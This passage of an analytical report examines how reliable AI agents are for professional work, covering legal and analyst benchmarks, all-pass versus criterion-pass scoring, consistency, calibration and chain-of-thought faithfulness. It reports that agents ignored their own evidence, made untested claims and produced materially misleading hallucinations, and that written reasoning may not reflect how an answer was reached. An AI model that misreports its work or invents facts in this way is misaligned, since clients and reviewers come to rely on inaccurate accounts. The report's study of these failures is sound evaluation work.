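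Evidence for the last prediction is mixed. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models did worse on River Crossing than on the Tower of Hanoi because the web contains fewer examples of long River Crossing puzzles. But in the replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work, and easily solved the far longer puzzle with 100 pairs. Here the puzzle's difficulty seems to have mattered more than its length or rarity.

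The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because most results are compatible with something between pattern matching and reasoning. Even the unit distance proof could count as retrieval if retrieval includes combining old steps in a new way, but then much of human mathematics might count too. Kambhampati himself told Science News that it is generally impossible to tell whether a system solved a problem by reasoning or from memory.

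One way around this is to control what the model has seen. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), from Arizona State University, describes models trained from scratch on artificial problems, so that the researchers knew which problems were new. They varied the type of task, the length of the reasoning and the format of the question, and found that chains of thought became unreliable once the problems went beyond the training data. This is the most direct evidence that chain-of-thought reasoning is narrow, but it is weaker evidence about commercial models, which have trained on so much text that far fewer problems are entirely unfamiliar to them.

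Reasoning models did very well on visual puzzles that resemble analogies, but Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found signs that they relied partly on what the researchers called "surface-level 'shortcuts'", Quanta Magazine reports. A model that relies on such shortcuts can score well until the puzzles change, much like the imagined bank system that took long files as a sign of default.

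Newer models still have trouble with unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models played games whose rules they had to work out. Opus 4.7 tended to adopt a false theory of a game and act on it aggressively. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but often failed to turn it into a plan. In a game based on reflection, it named the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This is roughly the behavior we would expect from approximate retrieval, although people also try familiar ideas first when they meet a new game.

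### Agents that ignored their own evidence

Analysts often have to change their minds when new evidence comes in. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents do this. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks followed a known recipe, such as setting up a computer simulation of a melting material. Others required the agent to investigate. In one, it had to identify the metals dissolved in a limited sample of an unknown solution by adding chemicals and observing the results.

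The best agents scored nearly perfectly on recipe tasks with detailed guidance. Even the best agent scored below 60% on the broadest versions of two investigations, identifying dissolved metals and working out a molecule's structure. An agent had under a 10% chance of succeeding at the same investigative task four times out of four.

The researchers labelled the steps in 619 written records of the agents' work. In 68% of the records, the agent ignored at least one result it had obtained. In 53%, it made a claim that it never tested, and in 71% it never updated a belief. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%, and several independent tests supported the same hypothesis in 7%.

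These figures rely on labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under test. That may not matter much, as its labels agreed with experts' about 96% of the time on a sample of 25 records. A more basic problem is that the labels describe only the text. If a model can calculate over a row of dots, an agent can presumably also use a result that it never mentions. Anyone who believes that chains of thought are unfaithful should therefore hesitate to conclude from them that an agent ignored its evidence.

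The agents also ignored evidence most often on the tasks they performed best, in 82% of records for recipe tasks compared with 60% for investigations. A recipe task seldom requires a change of mind, so an agent can overlook a result and still finish correctly. The low scores on investigations are a better reason to doubt these agents' conclusions than the rates of ignored evidence, because the scores don't depend on the labelling. Assessing a takeover target is more like an investigation than a recipe task, because a document found in the second week can overturn the view formed in the first.

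Ríos-García and colleagues also started the agents off with steps from a successful run. One or two steps improved results on recipe tasks, but on investigations the agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. Differences in the software around the model explained very little of the variation in success, and the paper concludes that developers will have to train models to reason better.

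Two later studies suggest that this is too pessimistic about what better instructions or newer models could do. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, published in July 2026, reports that an agent with an ordinary planning procedure never stated a belief and then updated it against the evidence. When a stricter procedure required the agent to record how probable it thought each hypothesis was and tie every change to a particular result, it did so throughout. This gives a reviewer a much better record, though the probability an agent writes down may still not determine its next step.

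*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether language models change their beliefs by the amount Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a chemist thinks there is a 50% chance that a solution contains silver, and runs a test that is positive for 90% of solutions with silver and 10% of those without. After a positive result, the probability should be 90%. Models that answered without reasoning did not follow the rule, but modern reasoning models calculated the probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. They can evidently handle evidence properly when someone has set out the hypotheses and the probabilities. In an investigation, the agent has to set these out itself, and Science News reports that agents built on reasoning models have not yet been given the laboratory test.

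### Which results apply to current models

The table shows which claims each experiment supports and which models the researchers tested.

| Experiment | Models | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dots, Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 | Text can be unfaithful |
| Incorrect chains, Kambhampati's laboratory | Models trained for the purpose | Text can be unfaithful |
| Idle steps, Shi and colleagues | Large open reasoning models | Text is partly unfaithful |
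| Long puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | Answers are unreliable on long problems; method may be narrow |
| Unfamiliar problems, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* | Models trained from scratch | Method is narrow |
| Visual puzzles, Mitchell's group | Reasoning models | Method is narrow even when answers are right |
| Laboratory tasks, Ríos-García and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B | Answers are unreliable in open-ended investigations |

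Evidence that models give unreliable answers goes out of date fastest. All the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that failures on some reasoning tasks, especially by small open models, may not carry over to the latest commercial models. The progress on long puzzles and running totals supports their view.

Stronger models may need to write out less of their reasoning, and the more they work out without writing it down, the less a reader can learn from the text about how they reached an answer. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from meaningless tokens, but a string of 300 numbers raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts together, according to earlier work by Greenblatt that Brauer and colleagues cite.

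Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments on the strongest models, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. Even for the unit distance proof, OpenAI released only a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another AI model. The "reasoning" a customer sees from a commercial model may therefore be a summary of text that itself might not reflect how the model computed its answer. Customers can still test whether a piece of evidence affects the answer. An insurer, for example, can resubmit a claim with one decisive fact changed, such as the date the policy lapsed, and see whether the decision changes.

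## How far is mostly right from entirely right?

Since a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how it reached its answer, a buyer mostly has to judge the finished work. A legal memo, for example, contains dozens of facts, sums and recommendations, and can be right about nearly all of them and still lead a client into a bad deal. Testers report two very different numbers for such work, and quoting only one can make the same system look almost perfect or almost useless.

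### A memo with 57 requirements

In May 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which tests whether agents can do the work that firms give junior lawyers. It has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law. Each begins with a request of about 50 words, written as a partner might write to an associate (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*). The agent also gets a folder of documents, only some of them relevant, and has to produce a finished piece of legal work.

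A language model then grades the work against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria written by experts. The benchmark has about 75,000 criteria, or roughly 60 per task.

One sample task concerns the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The agent has to find the clauses in Crestview's contracts that take effect if the company gets a new owner (change-of-control provisions) and write a memo on them for the deal team and the board. The folder contains eight important contracts and other documents that may not matter, such as an annual report and a pay plan. The task's writers planted nine legal issues in these files. The rubric has 57 criteria, four to nine per issue, covering the facts, the issue's seriousness, the money at stake and what the client should do.

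Some of the criteria are simple, such as whether the memo reports that a particular licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Others require more work, such as adding up the total financial exposure and reconciling definitions of "change of control" that differ between contracts.

The criterion-pass rate is the share of criteria that a system satisfies, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which it satisfies every criterion. A memo that meets 56 of 57 criteria scores 98% on the first measure and zero on the second.

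Harvey treats the all-pass rate as the real score. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because a missing issue could change the economics of the deal, force the team to redo the analysis before closing, or surface after closing. These outcomes are not equally bad, since redoing an analysis takes some hours of work but discovering a risk after closing may cost millions. The argument for giving no partial credit is therefore strongest where nobody is likely to find the missing issue in time.

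### The arithmetic of many criteria

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 satisfied 94.1% of the criteria on a set of tasks that Harvey keeps private, but it completed only 11.7% of those tasks without a failure. Harvey (2026) announced the lower figure, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives both.

Most of the gap follows from simple probability. If a task has n criteria and a system satisfies each with probability p, independently of the others, it satisfies all of them with probability pⁿ. For 60 criteria at 94.1%, that is 0.941⁶⁰, or about 2.6%. The table shows the same calculation for other values. The columns for 23 and 194 criteria correspond to the shortest and longest rubrics among the public tasks that Anthropic ran.

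| Criterion-pass rate | All pass, 23 criteria | All pass, 60 criteria | All pass, 194 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.9% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 94.1% | 24.7% | 2.6% | under 0.01% |
| 97% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 79.4% | 54.7% | 14.2% |
| 99.9% | 97.7% | 94.2% | 82.4% |

Opus 5's actual all-pass rate of 11.7% is more than four times the 2.6% that independent errors would give. Part of the difference comes from the unequal lengths of the rubrics, since short ones are much easier to pass. The median rubric in the public set has 56 criteria. If the private rubrics are similar, and the shorter half are spread evenly between 23 and 56, independent errors would produce an all-pass rate of at most about 7%. The rest of the difference means that errors cluster in some tasks more than they would by chance.

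We should expect missed criteria to cluster because of how the rubrics are built. An agent that overlooks one contract in the Crestview folder will fail every criterion about that contract's planted issue. Some tasks are also harder than others throughout. With 60 criteria per task, Opus 5 missed an average of about four in each task it failed, roughly the number attached to a single issue. But we can't tell from the two rates whether a typical failed memo omitted one whole issue or contained four unrelated slips, and a client would care a good deal about the difference.

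Anthropic also ran Opus 5 on 1,235 of the public tasks, using its own version of the testing software and another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge. The criterion-pass rate was 93.7%, slightly lower than on the private tasks, but the all-pass rate was higher, at 23.6%. This illustrates how little can be inferred from a criterion-pass rate about the share of work that is entirely right. It is not evidence that Opus 5 is twice as good as Harvey found, because the tasks, software and grading all differed.

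Because the curve is steep, all-pass rates can also rise suddenly. With 60 independent criteria, a system needs to satisfy 98.9% of them to get half its tasks entirely right, and 99.8% to get nine in ten. An improvement of five percentage points, from 94% to 99%, would turn a system that almost always leaves something to fix into one that usually doesn't.

### Scores in late 2026

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports Harvey's first results, published in late May. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an all-pass rate of 7.1%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 2.1%. The leader changed when the tasks were divided into three groups by area of law, and the paper concludes that firms will need to use several models. That may be right, but these results are weak evidence for it. If the private set already had its present 120 tasks, each group contained 40, and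 a single task changed a model's score in that group by 2.5 percentage points.

Two independent testing companies now run their own versions on the private tasks. On 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), meeting every criterion on 27.1% of tasks and 96.3% of the criteria overall. Meta's Muse Ember was next, with 25% of tasks fully correct, and cost about 12 cents a task compared with $10.55 for Gemini. With only 120 tasks, Gemini's true rate on work of this kind could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 36%, and first and fifth place are only four or five tasks apart. The ranking near the top is therefore uncertain, but it is fairly clear that even the best of the 44 models missed at least one criterion on most tasks.

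Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) introduced the other version in July. Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models tested passed no tasks. Artificial Analysis has since changed the scoring because Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations strongly affected which drafts lawyers preferred. Its *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit to a deliverable, even one that satisfies every criterion in the rubric, if it contains a material hallucination, a false statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Minor hallucinations, which are unlikely to affect the legal interpretation, do not affect the score.

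The table shows five of the leading entries at their highest settings.

| System | Criterion-pass rate | Material hallucinations per task | All-pass rate after the hallucination check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

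Muse Spark 1.3 satisfied the largest share of criteria of any system near the top, yet it made more than one seriously misleading statement per task on average. A rubric can miss such statements because it mainly lists what a memo should contain, and a memo can contain all of that along with an invented deadline that no criterion covers. Longer drafts may satisfy more criteria while also creating more opportunities for invention, although these figures don't establish that.

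Scores from the two companies' versions cannot be compared with each other, or with Harvey's own, because the software, judges and scoring rules differ. A buyer learns very little from a LAB score if the vendor doesn't name the version.

### Projects that last for weeks

Harvey's tasks put everything an agent needs in one folder, but in ordinary office work the relevant facts may be scattered across old emails, chat messages and several versions of a spreadsheet. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a benchmark built to resemble these conditions, with 91 tasks in four simulated projects that last several weeks. The projects cover data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for a heavy-industry company. They contain nearly 2,000 source files, some of which contradict one another, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack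 messages.

When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest criterion-pass rate but satisfied every criterion on only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. The difficulty of satisfying every criterion on a long rubric explains little about those 31 tasks, since a model that satisfies half the criteria or fewer isn't mostly right.

Artificial Analysis also worked out the smallest set of files an agent would have to read to satisfy each criterion. The strongest group of models satisfied about 55% of the criteria that depended only on the request, but about 40% of those that required five or more files. Weaker models' scores fell more as the number of files rose. Criteria that draw on many files may also be harder in other ways, so searching may not explain the whole decline. Still, the decline is a reason to expect more errors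 in a takeover assessment that depends on a hundred documents than in one that depends on three.

When weaker models failed, they often missed relevant files, produced unusable documents, or delivered nothing. Stronger models' failures were more often unmet requirements, including ones hidden in the source files. Incorrect or unfinished analysis was common at every level. Because this compares shares of each group's failures, stronger models did not necessarily leave more requirements unmet in total. But the pattern suggests that the remaining errors become harder to notice as models improve. A manager can see at once that a report is missing, but will not see that a finished report ignores an instruction in an earlier email unless they remember the email.

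The agents started each task without their work from earlier weeks. A mistake in the first week therefore couldn't spoil later work, as it might in a real project, but the agents also couldn't benefit from having already learned their way around the files.

Models have improved since June, but it is unclear how much more often they get a task entirely right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* ranks them by Elo, a chess-style rating that here combines the criterion-pass rate with judges' comparisons of pairs of documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, leads with 1811, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, has 1653. These ratings compare models with one another and do not show how often any of them gets a task entirely right, and the leaderboard gives no current figure to compare with June's 3%.

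Results on another benchmark of professional work look much better. In Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, which sets long tasks that require several office applications, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max succeeded on 59.1% of tasks in a single attempt, and the next best model on 47.1%. Complete success on realistic work is therefore not always rare. But scores can be higher because tasks have fewer criteria as well as because the work is easier. If a system had a 94.1% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would get 74% of tasks entirely right with five criteria per task, but 2.6% with 60. So buyers need to know how much each task requires to interpret a success rate for whole tasks.

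### Is all-pass grading fair?

Grading errors matter much more under all-pass scoring than under an average. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a memo satisfies, a perfect memo graded on 60 criteria would pass only about 55% of the time. A judge can also wrongly pass a criterion, but that error lets a memo pass only if nothing else is wrong with it.

Language-model judges can disagree about whether a task is complete. Vals AI's board averages two judges' verdicts on 120 tasks, or 240 verdicts in total. The leader's score of 27.08% corresponds to 65 passing verdicts, and because 65 is odd, the judges must have disagreed on at least one task. Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different developers and found that they showed little preference for their own developers' models. This reduces one source of bias, but the three judges may still share a misunderstanding of what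 a criterion requires.

Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to satisfy from the private set before Vals AI's current version. If each belonged to a different task, no agent could properly have passed 17 of the 120 tasks, and the highest possible score was about 86%. Vals AI also fixed a fault that had hidden tracked changes from the judges, so they could not see which words an agent had inserted or deleted. Anthropic made a similar repair and recovered some outputs that had been cut off. It estimates that these two changes together raised all-pass scores by only half a point to one point. The faults found so far therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 94% and 12%.

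A more serious complaint is that all criteria count equally. The rubrics cover formatting choices as well as dollar amounts and legal conclusions, and one formatting error fails a task just as one missed risk does. Harvey's argument about the deal with ten risks is a good reason to require a memo to find every risk, but not to treat a badly formatted table as the same kind of failure. If only 20 of 60 criteria were material, a system with a 94.1% chance of meeting each one would get all the material ones right about 30% of the time, but pass the full rubric only 2.6% of the time. Experienced lawyers can also reasonably disagree about some requirements, such as whether a risk deserves a "high" or a "medium" rating.

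Artificial Analysis already separates material hallucinations from minor ones. If it did the same for unmet criteria, it could report how often the work is free of material errors, which would be easier for buyers to use. This would take some effort, because lawyers would have to sort 75,000 criteria and wouldn't always agree. The company also reports how often judges find no more than one or two criteria unmet. Those drafts are nearly complete, but a single unmet criterion could still concern a clause that causes the deal to fail.

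All-pass grading can also be too generous. Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that simple pass-or-fail criteria can hide serious faults in a memo, such as naming the right legal doctrine but applying it wrongly, or citing a real case for something the case doesn't support. Thomson Reuters competes with Harvey, so it has an interest in this criticism, but a model that satisfied 96% of its criteria still had a high hallucination rate, which supports the argument. Work that meets every written requirement may also fail to address a client's problem that nobody anticipated.

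Who wrote the requirements matters too. Bob Ambrogi, the lawyer and journalist behind LawSites, points out that Harvey sells legal AI and that its team decided what counts as good legal work in the benchmark, though he doesn't think this makes LAB unreliable. Harvey doesn't necessarily gain from high scores, because low scores for models on their own can help it sell software that gets better work out of them. Independent testers reduce the risk that Harvey favours particular models, but they still use Harvey's rubrics.

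The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of these leaderboards reports how often a junior lawyer or consultant, given the same folder and request, would satisfy every criterion. Partners rarely return an associate's first draft without corrections, so the human rate might be low. The best model's 27% would be excellent if associates passed 15% of the tasks, and poor if they passed 80%. Harvey's comparison with the standards of legal practice describes how lawyers review work, but not how often first drafts pass review. OpenAI's GDPval does compare AI output with that of professionals, but its tasks and grading differ.

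### When a near miss is useful

To use these scores in the earlier formula for expected loss, e(1 − c)L, a buyer has to decide what counts as an error. If e is the share of memos that fail any criterion, it is about 73% for the leader on Vals AI's board. Combining that figure with the cost of a ruined acquisition would greatly exaggerate the expected loss, since many of the failures may be trivial. Using the 3.7% of criteria that the same model failed would understate it, because a client acts on the whole memo. The right e is the share of memos with a material error, and L should be the average cost of those errors. No published LAB score gives that share.

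Even without it, the results suggest that anyone who receives a memo from one of these agents should assume it has something wrong with it. Harvey hopes that lawyers will delegate tasks to agents and review their work, which makes sense only if a draft that fails the all-pass test can still be worth having.

The usefulness of a mostly right draft depends on how the reviewer can find its faults. Suppose that a lawyer needs ten hours to write the Crestview memo from scratch. If the agent's draft contains a total that doesn't match its parts and a recommendation without a deadline, the lawyer can spot both by reading the draft and might correct them in two hours. The draft would save eight hours, even though it would score zero. But if the agent overlooked a contract, the lawyer can't tell from the draft alone. Ruling that out means reading all eight contracts, which might take seven hours,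 so most of the saving disappears. Harvey's graders know there are nine issues because somebody planted them, but a lawyer on a real deal doesn't know how many there are.

A reviewer is also more likely to miss something when a draft contains several errors. If a memo contains four unrelated errors and the reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each, they will catch all four only 24% of the time, or 66% of the time if the chance is 90%. But if all four result from one overlooked contract, a reviewer who notices the contract will probably fix them all, so the chance stays near 70% or 90%. It therefore matters whether the errors on these benchmarks cluster around single issues, which testers could check using the verdicts they already have.

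Agents can do some of the repair themselves. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that checked a draft and then revised it had all-pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that skipped any later checking or revision scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are sizeable, given that the best model's all-pass rate was only 7.1%. But the agents chose whether to revise, and better models may revise more often. A buyer could test whether revision itself helps by instructing the same agent to revise on some tasks and not on others.

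A nearly correct answer is much less useful when nobody will fix it, because the user lacks the training or the system acts on its own. It can also matter when the error is found. A bank can correct a loan model error it discovers the next morning, but a buyer who discovers a cancelled licence after the Crestview sale has already paid.

Finding eight risks out of ten can be valuable, even without a way to find the missing two, when a lawyer is going to read all the contracts anyway. The lawyer can compare the agent's list with their own. If the lawyer finds nine of the ten risks and the agent's eight include the one the lawyer missed, the client hears about all ten.

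## Does it give the same answer twice, and does it know when it is wrong?

A client usually asks an agent for an analysis only once. Asking again could reveal an error, because if the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. A reviewer would also save time if an agent's stated confidence showed which answers to check first.

### Five attempts at the same question

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures repeatability on ordinary analyst work. It has 80 quantitative questions about real spreadsheets and documents in 14 fields, such as health spending, commodity trade and financial modelling. An agent can run code, fetch web pages and look at images before it submits an answer, which graders compare with a hidden reference answer. Each model makes five independent attempts at every question.

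The benchmark reports three figures. Pass@1 is the average share of questions a model solves on a single attempt. Pass@5 is the share it solves on at least one of five attempts, and pass^5 is the share it solves on all five.

When the benchmark launched in August 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@1 of the 26 models, 66%, and a pass^5 of 50%. With a 66% chance of passing each question, its pass^5 would have been only 0.66⁵, or 12.5%, so its failures must have been concentrated on certain questions.

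Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass@1 of 64%. It solved 81% of the 80 questions at least once but only 41% every time. It solved about 32 questions on some attempts but not others, and on those it was right a little over half the time.

Pass@1 is the more relevant figure for a client who asks once and acts on the answer. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on it than Claude Opus 5's 64%, but Opus 5 led on pass^5 with 54%. Artificial Analysis ranks models by pass^5 because an answer that is right only by luck still needs checking. But a consistent agent's answers need checking too, unless somebody knows which kinds of question it gets right. Consistency by itself doesn't reduce the number of errors, though it can make them easier to predict.

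### When repeated answers agree

A firm could check answers by asking each question five times and accepting an answer only if all five agree. This would be cheap, since the most expensive model to run at launch cost $1.98 per question. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the firm would accept the right answer to 33 questions and reject the answers to the 32 questions that Gemini got right only some of the time.

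The result for the other 15 depends on whether Gemini's wrong answers match. If it made a different mistake each time, the firm would reject those answers too, and accept no wrong answers. If it gave the same wrong answer all five times for each of the 15, the firm would accept all of them, and 31% of its accepted answers would be wrong. The three pass rates can't show which case is closer to the truth, because they measure only whether each answer was right.

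There is some reason to expect models to repeat their mistakes. Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models, and in 57% of them the agent chose a wrong source or interpretation early and kept to it. An ambiguous column heading that misleads an agent once will probably mislead it again. However, Artificial Analysis classified each attempt separately, so its results don't show how often a model repeated a mistake.

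Other kinds of error are more likely to vary between attempts. About half of Gemini's failures involved mistakes in modelling, scaling or adding up, and in 39% of failures it skipped verification. Careless slips like these would explain why it solved so many questions on some attempts but not others.

A second model may be a better check than a second attempt by the same model, because two models that go wrong in different ways are less likely to agree on the same wrong number. Grok 4.5 misread technical terms in 23% of its failures, compared with 48% for Kimi K3. But Grok overrode what the documents said with its own assumptions in 54% of its failures, more than was typical of the ten models.

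By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest pass^5 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, answering 50 of the 80 questions (62.5%) correctly on all five attempts. Inkling 2 Small had the best pass@1, at 71.3%, and Inkling 2 Mini had the best pass@5 (right at least once in five attempts), at 91.3%. Astra wasn't among the top three on pass@1, so it scored at most 70.5% there. At least 89% of its correct answers therefore came on questions it got right every time, a considerable improvement in repeatability over GPT-5.5's 76% in August. Even so, Astra made at least one mistake in five attempts on 30 of the 80 questions.

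### A separate measure of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents become more reliable as they become more accurate. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

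They ran each task five times and computed twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The measure closest to pass^5 is outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

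Suppose an airline's agent approves the same valid refund request on three attempts out of five. Then p is 0.6, so the task contributes (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. An agent that behaves like this on every task has an accuracy of 60% and a consistency of 0.04. A second agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same accuracy but a consistency of 1. The airline could learn which requests the second agent mishandles and send those to its staff.

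An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure means little without the accuracy figure. It slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents, too. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score about 0.2 on average, because some tasks would have mostly successes or mostly failures by luck.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and newer models did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and doesn't always use the same one. Over the 24 months the models span, the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

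Some of this variation occurs even without deliberate randomness. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a developer allowed it, so that the software would always choose the most probable token, but results still differed between runs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how busy the server is. That small difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may then change.

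The wording of a request mattered too. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, and many models did worse on them, though the same models mostly coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors. Two analysts at one firm could therefore get different valuations because they phrased a request differently, and neither would have reason to suspect the wording.

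### Which answers should a reviewer check?

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was in its result, then measured the calibration and discrimination of these ratings. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent is perfectly calibrated, answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured it by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. Random ratings would put the success first in about half of the pairs.

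An agent can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Suppose it produces 100 valuations, 20 of them wrong, and reports 80% confidence in each. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but a firm that can check only 20 valuations can't use it to choose which ones. A random 20 would include about four of the wrong ones.

If 15 of the wrong valuations were among the 20 with the lowest confidence, the same amount of checking would reach 15 errors instead of four. The highest possible value of c in the formula for expected loss, e(1 − c)L, would rise from 20% to 75%. The stated percentages don't have to be accurate for this to work. An agent that reports 99% for its good answers and 97% for its bad ones is badly overconfident, but a reviewer who starts with the lowest percentages will still find the errors.

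Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. So discrimination, which reviewers need most, has improved less dependably than calibration, at least on open-ended tasks.

Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at recognizing its own mistakes. If a model always reports 90% confidence, raising its accuracy from 60% to 90% makes it perfectly calibrated, but its ratings still don't show which answers are wrong. Faulty tests can also make calibration look worse than it is. Agents' calibration scores were better on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks than on all 50, as we would expect if errors in some answer keys had caused confident, correct work to be marked wrong.

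An agent's rating of its own work can also mislead when the agent has misread the question. If it reads a budget figure in millions of dollars as thousands, every later step may look consistent, so it may report high confidence. The early wrong interpretations in AA-AnalystAgent are errors of this type, although Artificial Analysis did not measure confidence. A firm can test an agent's ratings by comparing them with a few hundred checked answers from the firm's own work.

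An agent could also decline to answer when its evidence is weak. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a system as behaving reliably when it detects a gap in its reasoning and refers the case to a person. Pass^5 gives no credit for this, so an agent that declined 15 questions would score the same as one that answered them wrongly, although the first would be much safer to use.

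Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the written reasoning before it is unsound. That standard suits work where someone is entitled to know the reasons for an answer. It is harder to defend elsewhere, because a model can give a good answer even when its written steps don't describe how it got there.

### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. They accept that separate measures would be redundant for a perfectly accurate model, which would always be consistent and could state complete confidence in every answer without being wrong. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

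The reply is right about most current agents, but the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy is perfect. An agent with average accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², because the average of squares is never less than the square of the average. That minimum is only 0.10 at 66% accuracy, but it rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so a highly accurate agent has to be consistent.

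High accuracy mostly brings consistency with it, but it doesn't ensure discrimination, the ability to signal which answers are wrong. An agent that is right 99% of the time may give no hint of which answer in a hundred is wrong, so a reviewer would have to check all hundred to find it. Discrimination therefore still matters for the most consequential work, even at that level of accuracy.

The Princeton results have limits as evidence about analytic work. They come from two benchmarks, and neither includes anything like a valuation or a legal memo. The researchers ran each benchmark with only one version of the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different version might have produced a different pattern. They also note that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The newest OpenAI model in the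 study was GPT-5.5, so the results can't show whether the later gain in repeatability on AA-AnalystAgent extends to other work.

### A constant chance of failure

Most of these tasks are short compared with a takeover assessment or a year's accounts. The best-known measurements of longer work come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's statistical model predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

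The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested in May 2025 that a very simple rule could explain how success declines with length. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon, h, is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is

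S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

To find the horizon for any other success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

T_p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third (0.322) of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth (0.0145) of it. An agent with an even chance of completing a 12-hour task would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

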